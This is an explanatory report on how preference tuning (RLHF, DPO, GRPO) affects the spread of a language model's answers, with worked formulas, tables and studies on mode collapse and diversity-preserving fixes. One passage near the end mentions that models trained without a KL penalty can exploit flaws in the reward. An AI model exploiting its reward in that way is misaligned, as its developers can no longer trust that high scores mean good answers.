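# Can preference tuning cut harmful variability while keeping useful diversity?

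## What varies between answers to the same prompt, and how preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People or another AI model judge which of several answers is better, and the training then makes answers like the better ones more likely. Developers use it to make a model pleasant, useful, and unwilling to help with dangerous requests. As a side effect, the model's answers to the same prompt usually become more similar to one another. Whether that is desirable depends on the prompt.

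Suppose someone sends a model three prompts, five times each, each time in a new conversation. For "What is the capital of Australia?", all five answers should name Canberra, and it hardly matters whether one adds a line about Parliament House. For a request for working instructions to make a nerve agent, all five should withhold the instructions, because anyone who is refused can ask again. For "Write me a short story about a lighthouse", the five stories shouldn't all be about a lonely keeper and a ghost ship.

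Harmful variability here means differences between samples that change whether a factual answer is true or a response is safe. Useful diversity means differences between acceptable answers that give the user real alternatives. Ideally, preference tuning would remove harmful variability and keep useful diversity.

### Where the differences come from

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The decoder, the software that picks the next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. One different draw early in a story can change everything that follows.

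A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Softmax divides each score z by the temperature T, so token i has probability exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over the whole vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example of a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request | Token entropy |
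|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.24 |

The last column gives the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each token's probability. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability. With four tokens, its maximum is about 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

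Developers can also limit which tokens the model can sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical answers from a commercial service, because the provider's servers process requests in changing batches and small numerical differences can shift the probabilities.

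Raising the temperature adds variety, but it makes mistakes more likely as well as acceptable alternatives. In the table, going from 1 to 2 makes the agent more likely to escalate or ask a question, which may be fine, but it also quadruples the chance that the agent denies the request. Preference tuning is more promising because training changes the scores themselves, and can in principle change them differently for different prompts.

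### From base model to assistant

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and fragments of web pages. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining.

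Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference tuning. It trains the model to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. SFT is not itself preference tuning, because nothing in it marks one answer as better than another.

In preference tuning, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and label the one that people preferred. Many then use these pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer a single score. The standard version assumes that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives it about 73%, and a 60–40 split among raters in favor of A corresponds to a gap of about 0.4.

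In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so optimizing for its score without limit leads to strange answers. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the answer probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the language model as it was before RLHF. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution, described in the next section.

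Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For each pair, it measures how much the probability of each answer has changed relative to the reference model, then trains the model to widen the difference in favor of the better answer. Lambert stresses that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF, with the same β, using a fixed collection of pairs.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one prompt and compares them. Each answer's signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the signals are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training pushes the model towards the two good ones. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO is preference tuning when its rewards come from a reward model. The rewards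 can also come from a program that checks, for example, whether the final number in a maths answer is right, but that is a separate part of post-training.

In their standard forms, none of these methods rewards variety itself. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so the fifth story about the ghost ship gets the same score as the first. GRPO compares the answers in a group, but only on quality, not on how much they differ.

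### Four ways to measure spread

Token entropy is easy to compute, but it is nearly useless on its own for this report's question because it measures variation in both wording and meaning. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who use this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed counting meanings instead.

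Their method samples several answers (ten, in most of their tests) and sorts them into clusters. Two answers share a cluster when each one implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. In the simplest version the share of answers in cluster c gives its probability p(c), and semantic entropy is the entropy of those shares:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

If ten answers to the question about Australia are all worded differently, and seven name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, their semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If each wording is counted as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, whatever the answers mean.

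| Ten answers, each worded differently | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All name Canberra | 2.30 | 0 | 10 |
| Seven Canberra, two Sydney, one Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.80 | 7 |
| All name Sydney | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |

Some researchers rescale the figure to run from 0 to 1. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false answers, divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, which turns 0.80 into 0.35.

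Counting meanings identifies errors better than plain entropy does. Across 30 pairings of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for plain entropy. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023, but the reasoning behind the method doesn't depend on their age. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that the method does not catch the errors in the bottom row of the table, where a model always gives the same wrong answer and so has a semantic entropy of zero. The clustering can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as two meanings.

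The meaning of a high score also depends on the prompt. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats high semantic entropy as a sign that a model is uncertain between incompatible answers. That is a sensible interpretation for questions about capital cities. But ten lighthouse stories with ten different plots would also score high, and in that case the variety is desirable.

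Researchers can also measure diversity with embedding distance. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar topics. Researchers compute the cosine similarity of every pair of answers (the dot product of their lists divided by the product of the lists' magnitudes), then average the results. A lower average means greater diversity. This method takes little compute and works on texts of any length, but it measures general resemblance. It can easily score "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" as similar, because they have nearly the same wording and the same topic, even though they give different answers.

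Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, measure functional diversity by counting two answers as different only if a person who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The team trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled themselves, used it to group ten sampled answers, and reported the number of groups, which they call distinct-k. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea with 15 samples, but divides the number of groups by the number of samples and also reports embedding similarity. *MemBubble* (2026), which tests how an assistant's memory of past conversations affects its answers, still uses this definition for models as recent as GPT-5.6-Luna.

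A model that gives more distinct answers isn't necessarily better, because bad answers can also be very different from each other. On *NoveltyBench*'s own prompts, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers in ten, and the tiny Llama 3.2-1B gave 6.74. The benchmark's second score adds up the quality of the answers and gives no credit for repeats. Llama 3.2-1B got 2.81 on it, below GPT-4o's 3.27 and far below the 4.63 of Gemma 2-2B, another small model, which gave fewer distinct answers than Llama.

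*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared these measures with the judgments of annotators, who decided whether paired answers differed in a way that mattered. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking, vocabulary overlap correlated with the majority verdict at 0.63, embedding distance at 0.78 and the *NoveltyBench* classifier at 0.60. On questions with a single correct answer, the figures dropped to 0.25, 0.43 and 0.37. Vocabulary overlap and embedding distance therefore did worst on the prompts where a difference is most likely to be an error. The classifier's lowest figure, 0.13, came on questions with many correct answers, such as a request to name one Spanish-speaking country. Language models told what counts as a difference for each kind of task reached 0.90 to 0.94. The study is small, with 105 pairs of answers,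 all from GPT-4o, and 11 annotators for each version of the question, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim about diversity that rests on word counts or embeddings alone.

### Which variation is good

In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) sorts prompts into four contexts by what the answer is for. In the epistemic context, which covers factual questions and reasoning, variation in meaning is error ("madness"). In the interactional context, which covers stories, brainstorming and open questions, the user wants that variation ("magic"). In the safety context, sameness is good ("heaven") because a model must still refuse a harmful request when it is paraphrased, translated or framed as role-play. The societal context concerns which people and views appear in the answers, and sameness there is the "sin". For example, if every engineer in a model's stories comes from the same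 majority group, the stories leave out everyone else.

One prompt can make demands that belong to several of these contexts. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Every answer must get the drug interactions right and avoid suggesting a dangerous dose, but the user is best served by a range of treatments. The right amount of variation also depends on which aspect of the answers is compared. Ten programs for the same task can differ line by line as long as they all produce the correct result.

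Dhingra also offers an explanation for why post-training tends to reduce diversity. Safety and factual accuracy both reward sameness, so ordinary post-training serves both by making answers more alike. Because training changes all of the model's output, stories and opinions also become more alike, even though they don't need to. Dhingra bases this argument on a reading of the literature, without an experiment, and says the framework exposes conflicts without resolving them. If the argument is right, the harm comes from spillover between kinds of prompt, and a method that kept them separate could avoid it.

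Someone still has to decide which context a prompt belongs to. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* argues that the loss of diversity should be a central concern of AI safety, and proposes that the people affected encode their own context and values in the measurement. Its experiment found gender bias in the stories that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote from an open-ended prompt, which a count of distinct plots could miss.

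### An early finding: better code, blander reviews

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) showed in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* that a narrower range of answers can be helpful or harmful. They define generative monoculture as a model's answers varying less than the human-written texts it probably learned from, on a chosen attribute such as the sentiment of a review or the algorithm in a program.

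The book-review experiment used 742 books from Goodreads, with ten human reviews each, and up to ten reviews per book sampled from several models. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. Among the human reviews, 2.8% of books had an average above 0.95, which in practice means that every review was positive. The figure was similar for the Llama 2 base model, at 5.9%. It was 44.7% for Vicuna, which is Llama 2 after SFT, and 82.1% for Llama-2-chat, the version with RLHF. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it was 100% with the same prompt, so their reviews did not show which books had divided readers.

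Wu and colleagues compared human solutions to 100 easy problems from the competition site Codeforces with solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms and looked much more alike. They were also more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt, ran faster, and used less memory. Most people who need a working program would accept less variety for these gains, but Wu and colleagues warn that companies using similar code could end up with the same security holes.

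Simple remedies had limited effect. Telling Llama-2-chat to write as a particular person cut the share of uniformly praised books from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above 2.8%. At a temperature of 1.5 without trimming unlikely tokens, only about half of its reviews met the study's standard for readability.

Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces diversity the most. Their review figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because Vicuna and Llama-2-chat learned from different data, and Llama-2-chat went through its own SFT before RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured each stage separately and found that diversity collapsed at SFT in one branch of a model family and at DPO in another. The coding half of Wu and colleagues' study has no base model, since the open models could not solve the problems. It shows that narrow output can be good, but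 it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preference tuning.

### Hard cases, and a fair test

Some prompts, such as factual questions the model cannot answer, don't fit neatly into those that call for sameness or those that call for variety. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one that differs by a single letter. Training could make the answers agree by teaching the model to always give the wrong variant. The user would then be worse off, and would also lose the disagreement between samples, which had been a usable warning that the answer might be wrong. Consistently answering "I don't know" would be better, but a model that gave that answer to every question would be useless. Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions therefore need to be counted separately.

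Borderline requests raise a similar difficulty. A question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous may come from a worried parent or from someone at risk. If five samples out of ten refuse and five give careful safety advice, no sample is unsafe, but whether the parent gets help depends on chance. Dhingra describes a middle way called safe completion, in which the model leaves out the harmful detail but still addresses what the person needs. Several different safe completions may be fine. Counting refusals alone would miss this and would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

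Some encyclopedic questions have more than one fair framing, such as "Why is Isaac Newton famous?", an example from Jain and colleagues. One accurate answer can lead with gravity and another with optics. Jain and colleagues warn that pushing a model to vary such answers could lead it to misrepresent history. Annotators also agree less about what counts as a difference between these answers, with 85% of their judgements matching, compared with 99% for questions with one correct answer. A model can also put several framings into one answer and repeat that answer every time. Measures that compare samples will then show no diversity, even though each user has seen all of those framings.

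A fair test of preference tuning therefore runs the same trained model, at the same sampling settings, on prompts where variation is harmful and prompts where it is useful. Showing that a different model does well on each kind is not enough, because a user has only one model at a time. The test should measure accuracy and semantic entropy on factual questions, and the rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals on dangerous requests. On stories, ideas and opinions, it should measure functional diversity and quality or, where the aim is a fair range of views, compare the model's range with the range that people actually hold. The tuned model should be compared with the model just before the tuning stage, since otherwise the differences may come from SFT. Prompting tricks and SFT can also change the spread, which makes them useful comparisons, but their success is not evidence that preference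 tuning works.

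## How the reward and the KL penalty set the spread of answers

The exact solution to the trade-off between reward and the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO shows that a single training objective can make factual answers consistent while leaving stories varied, as long as the rewards are right. It also shows that a small error in the rewards can quickly remove that variety.

### The formula

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability, and r(x,y) for the reward. Training tries to maximize

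average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term is the average of ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree on every probability.

The maximum takes only a few lines to find. Since r equals β ln exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the whole objective becomes −β times the average of ln[π/(π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The bottom of that fraction doesn't sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its sum, Z(x), to get a proper distribution:

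π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is now β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π matches π* exactly and the KL term is zero.

Z(x) cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

Tuning therefore multiplies the reference odds by a factor that depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0 gives a factor of 1, a gap of 0.2 gives 7.4, and a gap of 0.5 gives 148. A β that changes the odds only slightly with one reward model can change them greatly with another whose scores are more spread out.

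### One objective, two kinds of prompt

Suppose the reference model answers a factual question correctly 60% of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. The reward model scores the right answer 0.5 higher than either wrong one. With β = 0.1, the odds of the right answer against each wrong one rise from 3:1 to about 445:1, and its probability rises to just over 0.995.

When asked for a lighthouse story, the same model chooses among four equally good plots with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the reward model scores all four the same, tuning leaves these probabilities unchanged. The entropy stays at 1.28 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms), near the maximum of 1.39 for four plots. Nobody had to label either prompt as factual or creative, because the reward gaps between answers already differed across the two prompts.

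Now suppose the reward model gives the most typical plot 0.2 more reward than its quality justifies, perhaps because annotators tend to like familiar text. That plot's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.83, and the entropy falls to 0.62.

| Prompt (β = 0.1) | Reference probabilities | After tuning | Entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, right answer scores 0.5 higher | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.996, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.95, 0.03 |
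| Factual, a wrong answer scores 0.5 higher | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.020, 0.974, 0.007 | 0.95, 0.14 |
| Story, equal scores | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28, 1.28 |
| Story, typical plot scores 0.2 higher | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | 1.28, 0.62 |

The second row is the case of the cancer drug from the previous section, where the answers become consistently wrong.

The formula also never gives an answer zero probability if the reference model gives it some. If the reference model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and a refusal earns 0.5 more reward, the tuned model still complies about once in 1,300 attempts. Making the model safe against someone who keeps asking would require a much larger reward gap.

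### What goes wrong

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the odds formula to show that collapse can be the correct solution to the problem developers set. In those cases, even perfect optimization and unlimited computing power would not prevent it.

Equal rewards don't even out a skewed reference model. If the reference gives one plot 97% and three equally good plots 1% each, perfect tuning keeps those probabilities, and lowering β doesn't change them. This matters because the reference is usually the model after SFT, which may already have narrowed the range of answers.

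When rewards differ, a small β turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues take as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if both are equally likely under the reference. In one of their simulations, two good groups of answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, but the reference gave the lower-scoring group more probability. By the formula, the higher-scoring group should become the more likely one once β falls below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. One group usually has most of the probability, and the two share it only when β is near the crossover.

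Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that tuning also amplifies majority preferences. If a share p of raters prefer one answer to another, a well-fitted reward model scores it higher by ln[p/(1 − p)]. Tuning divides this gap by β and exponentiates the result. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the final odds are therefore the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so this power is usually between 10 and 100.

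| Raters who prefer answer A | Probability of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

On a factual question, this can be what a developer wants. If 80% of raters recognize the right answer and the rest make mistakes, tuning acts like a majority vote and removes the mistakes. On a question of taste, the same process removes the answers that the other 20% prefer. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally. A tuned model could still use one of them nearly every time.

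### Is the KL penalty or the reward responsible?

Researchers accept the formula but disagree about which part of the objective causes the collapse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point to the reference model inside the KL penalty. They show that even if the reward model captured exactly how many people prefer each answer, the tuned model would not give the answers in those proportions. Suppose β = 1, so there is no amplification, and 60% of people would rather have tea suggested than coffee. If the reference model suggests coffee nine times out of ten, the tuned model suggests it 86% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form preference collapse, in which the reference model gives an answer almost no probability and the tuned model therefore almost never gives it, even though some people prefer it.

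They checked how skewed real reference models are by sampling pairs of responses from models built on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference's relative probability for one response in a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They acknowledge that length may explain part of this, because every added token lowers the probability of a whole text. The result therefore probably overstates how much the reference concentrates on particular ideas, since the probability of one idea can be spread over many wordings.

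Others object to the type of KL penalty. The standard one, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's answers, so it has a reputation for "mode-seeking", or settling on one peak of a distribution and ignoring the rest. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in GRPO to this property, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend other f-divergences as penalties. Both works concern reasoning tasks with checkable rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, to distributions with several peaks, whereas a language model is flexible enough to fit them all. They also show that the optimum under a forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's answers instead, is βπ_ref/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep the same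 odds relative to each other as in the reference model. Xiao and colleagues likewise find that switching to another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias they describe.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to reward maximization itself. They study the course of training as well as its end point. The average reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so the update to an answer's score is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average). Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.4, but their updates are 0.16 and 0.08. The more common answer's score rises faster even though the answer is no better,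 and its lead makes its next update larger.

In this account, a KL penalty only opposes the collapse. But the theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. If all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the feedback needs some answers to earn less than others. The theorem also covers only the average reward, without a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the odds back towards those of the reference, and with any β above zero, perfect training still ends at π*.

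*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference can produce. This guarantee is correct but weak, since that probability can be tiny. With an 80–20 split among raters and β = 0.1, the minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million.

Much of this dispute comes from comparing the tuned model with different baselines. Relative to the reference model, reward gaps narrow the answers and the KL penalty limits the narrowing. A very large β, the penalty's weight, leaves the model almost unchanged, while a β near zero leaves only the top-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues themselves prove that, without any penalty, a 51–49 split among raters produces a model that always gives the answer the 51% prefer. Relative to an even spread, or to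 the shares of people who hold each preference, the KL penalty is also part of the problem because it preserves the reference's skew, but dropping it would make matters worse. *SAGE*, a method for reasoning models, keeps the penalty and changes the reference instead, on the grounds that models without the penalty can exploit flaws in the reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* partially defends RLHF for groups with mixed preferences and traces the worst outcomes to a mismatch between the reference model and the source of the preference data.

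The formula and the account by Sinha and colleagues do predict different things when several answers earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, and anything else earned 0. The formula predicts that the odds of 1 against 2 would not change. Instead, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty. Most of these runs settled on 1, which was more likely from the start, but not all did. The formula cannot explain a switch to 2, but feedback during training can, if chance puts the less likely number ahead early on.

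*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation for why real training can lose more diversity than the formula requires. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, so training is limited to distributions that the network can represent. When β is small, the objective gives far more weight to the share of valid answers than to closeness to the reference, so a model that always gives one valid answer can score higher than a more varied model that sometimes makes mistakes. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

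### Repairing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above the threshold, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z, and then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β · ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

In the formula for π*, the extra term exactly cancels the reference's skew, so all good answers become equally likely. In the lighthouse example, the plot with a reference probability of 0.1 gets an extra 0.14 in reward, and all four plots end up with a probability of 0.25. The unearned bonus also disappears, because every plot above the threshold gets its reward from the anchor. On a factual question, wrong answers should fall below the threshold and keep their low rewards, so MARA could be selective without labels for the prompts.

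MARA's effect depends on where the reward threshold falls. When the range of rewards isn't known, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. If a confident wrong answer scores above the threshold, MARA makes it as likely as the right one. MARA also evens out probability across exact texts rather than ideas, so a plot that can be told in more ways still gets a larger share.

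With MARA, many runs on the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers almost equally often. The test closer to ordinary preference tuning used Qwen3-1.7B, a reward model and a set of creative prompts. RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method, lowered the number of distinct answers from 4.01 to 3.88, and GRPO lowered it to 3.96. MARA raised it to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, and both versions scored higher than GRPO and RLOO on a second reward model that was not used in training. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version stands out, and RLOO and GRPO had reduced the number of distinct answers only slightly. Diversity measured by embeddings fell in every tuned model, including those trained with MARA. None of the experiments tested factual accuracy or refusals.

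Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by that answer's probability. This removes the advantage that common answers have during training, and the probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards. Their version of GRPO divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group, with a lower limit on the frequency so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards. The remaining steps are the same as in standard GRPO.

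They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, such as all the three-dimensional structures consistent with a view from above. The model found 32% of the valid structures with ordinary GRPO and 90% with the new method. The share rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, and from 10% to 61% on puzzles about logical rules. The method can be sensitive to its settings. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, raising the group size from 16 to 32 with the same lower limit reduced the share from 44% to 26%.

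These gains are large, but they are not evidence about preference tuning, because a program checks the answers in HypoSpace. Free text is harder because two stories almost never match word for word, so another model would have to group the ones that count as the same outcome. Making probabilities proportional to reward is also a poor target for factual questions unless wrong answers earn zero. If the right answer scores 1.0 and two wrong ones score 0.5 each, the model should end up right only half the time. With the same scores, ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 makes the right answer nearly certain.

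### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Another approach leaves the rewards alone and changes the penalty. The KL penalty has two parts, which a little algebra separates:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · (average of ln π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers, so this term rewards variety. The other term rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Standard RLHF and DPO give both terms the same weight.

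Xiao and colleagues first dropped the part of the KL penalty that involves the reference model and gave entropy a weight of 1. In theory, the tuned model then gives each answer in proportion to people's preferences. But meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and without the reference model, nothing kept OPT-1.3B from producing them. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is token by token, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. They then restored the KL penalty for texts that the reference model considers very unlikely. With this change, the model's probabilities came 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than with standard RLHF, on a measure they designed for the purpose. This shows that the training moved the model towards its target, but not that users saw a better range of answers.

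Slocum and colleagues keep both parts everywhere and give them separate weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximizes the average reward plus α times the entropy plus β times the average of ln π_ref. The derivation above works again and gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the standard formula. With a larger α, reward gaps and the reference model's skew both have less effect. At α = 1, a 60–40 split among raters stays 60–40 in the tuned model's answers if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Another version trains directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, and differs from DPO only in the weight on the tuned model's own probabilities.

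The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens. Raising the ordinary per-token temperature makes an odd token slightly more likely at every step, and the risk accumulates over a long answer. If each token had a 1% chance of being nonsensical, only 13% of 200-token answers would contain no nonsensical tokens. SPL flattens the distribution over complete answers but keeps their order, so the most likely answer under DPO is still the most likely.

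Slocum and colleagues first tested SPL on general chat. They tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons between assistant answers, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They used three measures of quality and three of diversity. On all nine pairings, SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling. On six, it also beat DPO with top-k, top-p and min-p sampling (min-p drops tokens that are far less likely than the top one). In two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced strings of non-words. SPL at a ratio of 2 gave varied stories that were mostly readable, with some odd sentences. The diversity measures were embedding distance and ratings by GPT-4o mini, and neither directly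 counts the alternatives a user would find useful.

The drawback is clearer in the mathematics results. For these, Slocum and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and counted a problem as solved if any of N attempts was correct.

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, ratio 1.1 | SPL, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
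| GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH easy, 1 attempt | 22.5% | 17.0% | 18.0% | 15.1% |
| MATH hard, 128 attempts | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. Variety helps when a model gets 128 attempts at a hard problem. If it raises the chance of success on each attempt from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of at least one success rises from 47% to 72%. Easy problems need only a few attempts anyway. But a single answer from SPL is correct less often than one from DPO, by about 10 percentage points on easy GSM8K problems. The variety that helps when a checker can pick a correct answer from many attempts is therefore harmful to someone who asks only once. The best ratio also differed between the two datasets, and a ratio of 1.2 did worse than plain DPO on hard GSM8K problems. When both methods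 used min-p sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

The last test measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. When a calibrated model gives an option a 70% probability, that option is right about 70% of the time. DPO made the model overconfident, and SPL reversed this, eventually making calibration better than it was before preference tuning. Ratios slightly above 1 also improved accuracy a little. Better calibration also helps keep disagreement between samples usable as a warning of error. But accuracy here counts only the most probable option. A calibrated model that samples its answers will be wrong in about 30% of the cases where it is 70% sure, so good calibration and consistent answers are different goals.

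### The same control, turned the other way

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, use almost the same objective for the opposite purpose. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy part of the KL penalty by a factor they also call α. This factor times β equals the α in SPL. Setting the factor to 1 gives ordinary DPO, but they mostly set it below 1 to make the model's answers more concentrated.

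Omura and colleagues also tuned a Mistral-7B model after SFT, with three random seeds for each setting. A factor of 0.9 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 26.4% to 28.8%, though this difference was about as large as the variation between seeds. It brought smaller gains in coding, general knowledge and following instructions, and entropy fell from 1.32 to 1.11. Lower factors also helped on GSM8K when the model had many attempts. This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that variety helped only on the hard problems, because Omura and colleagues averaged over the whole dataset.

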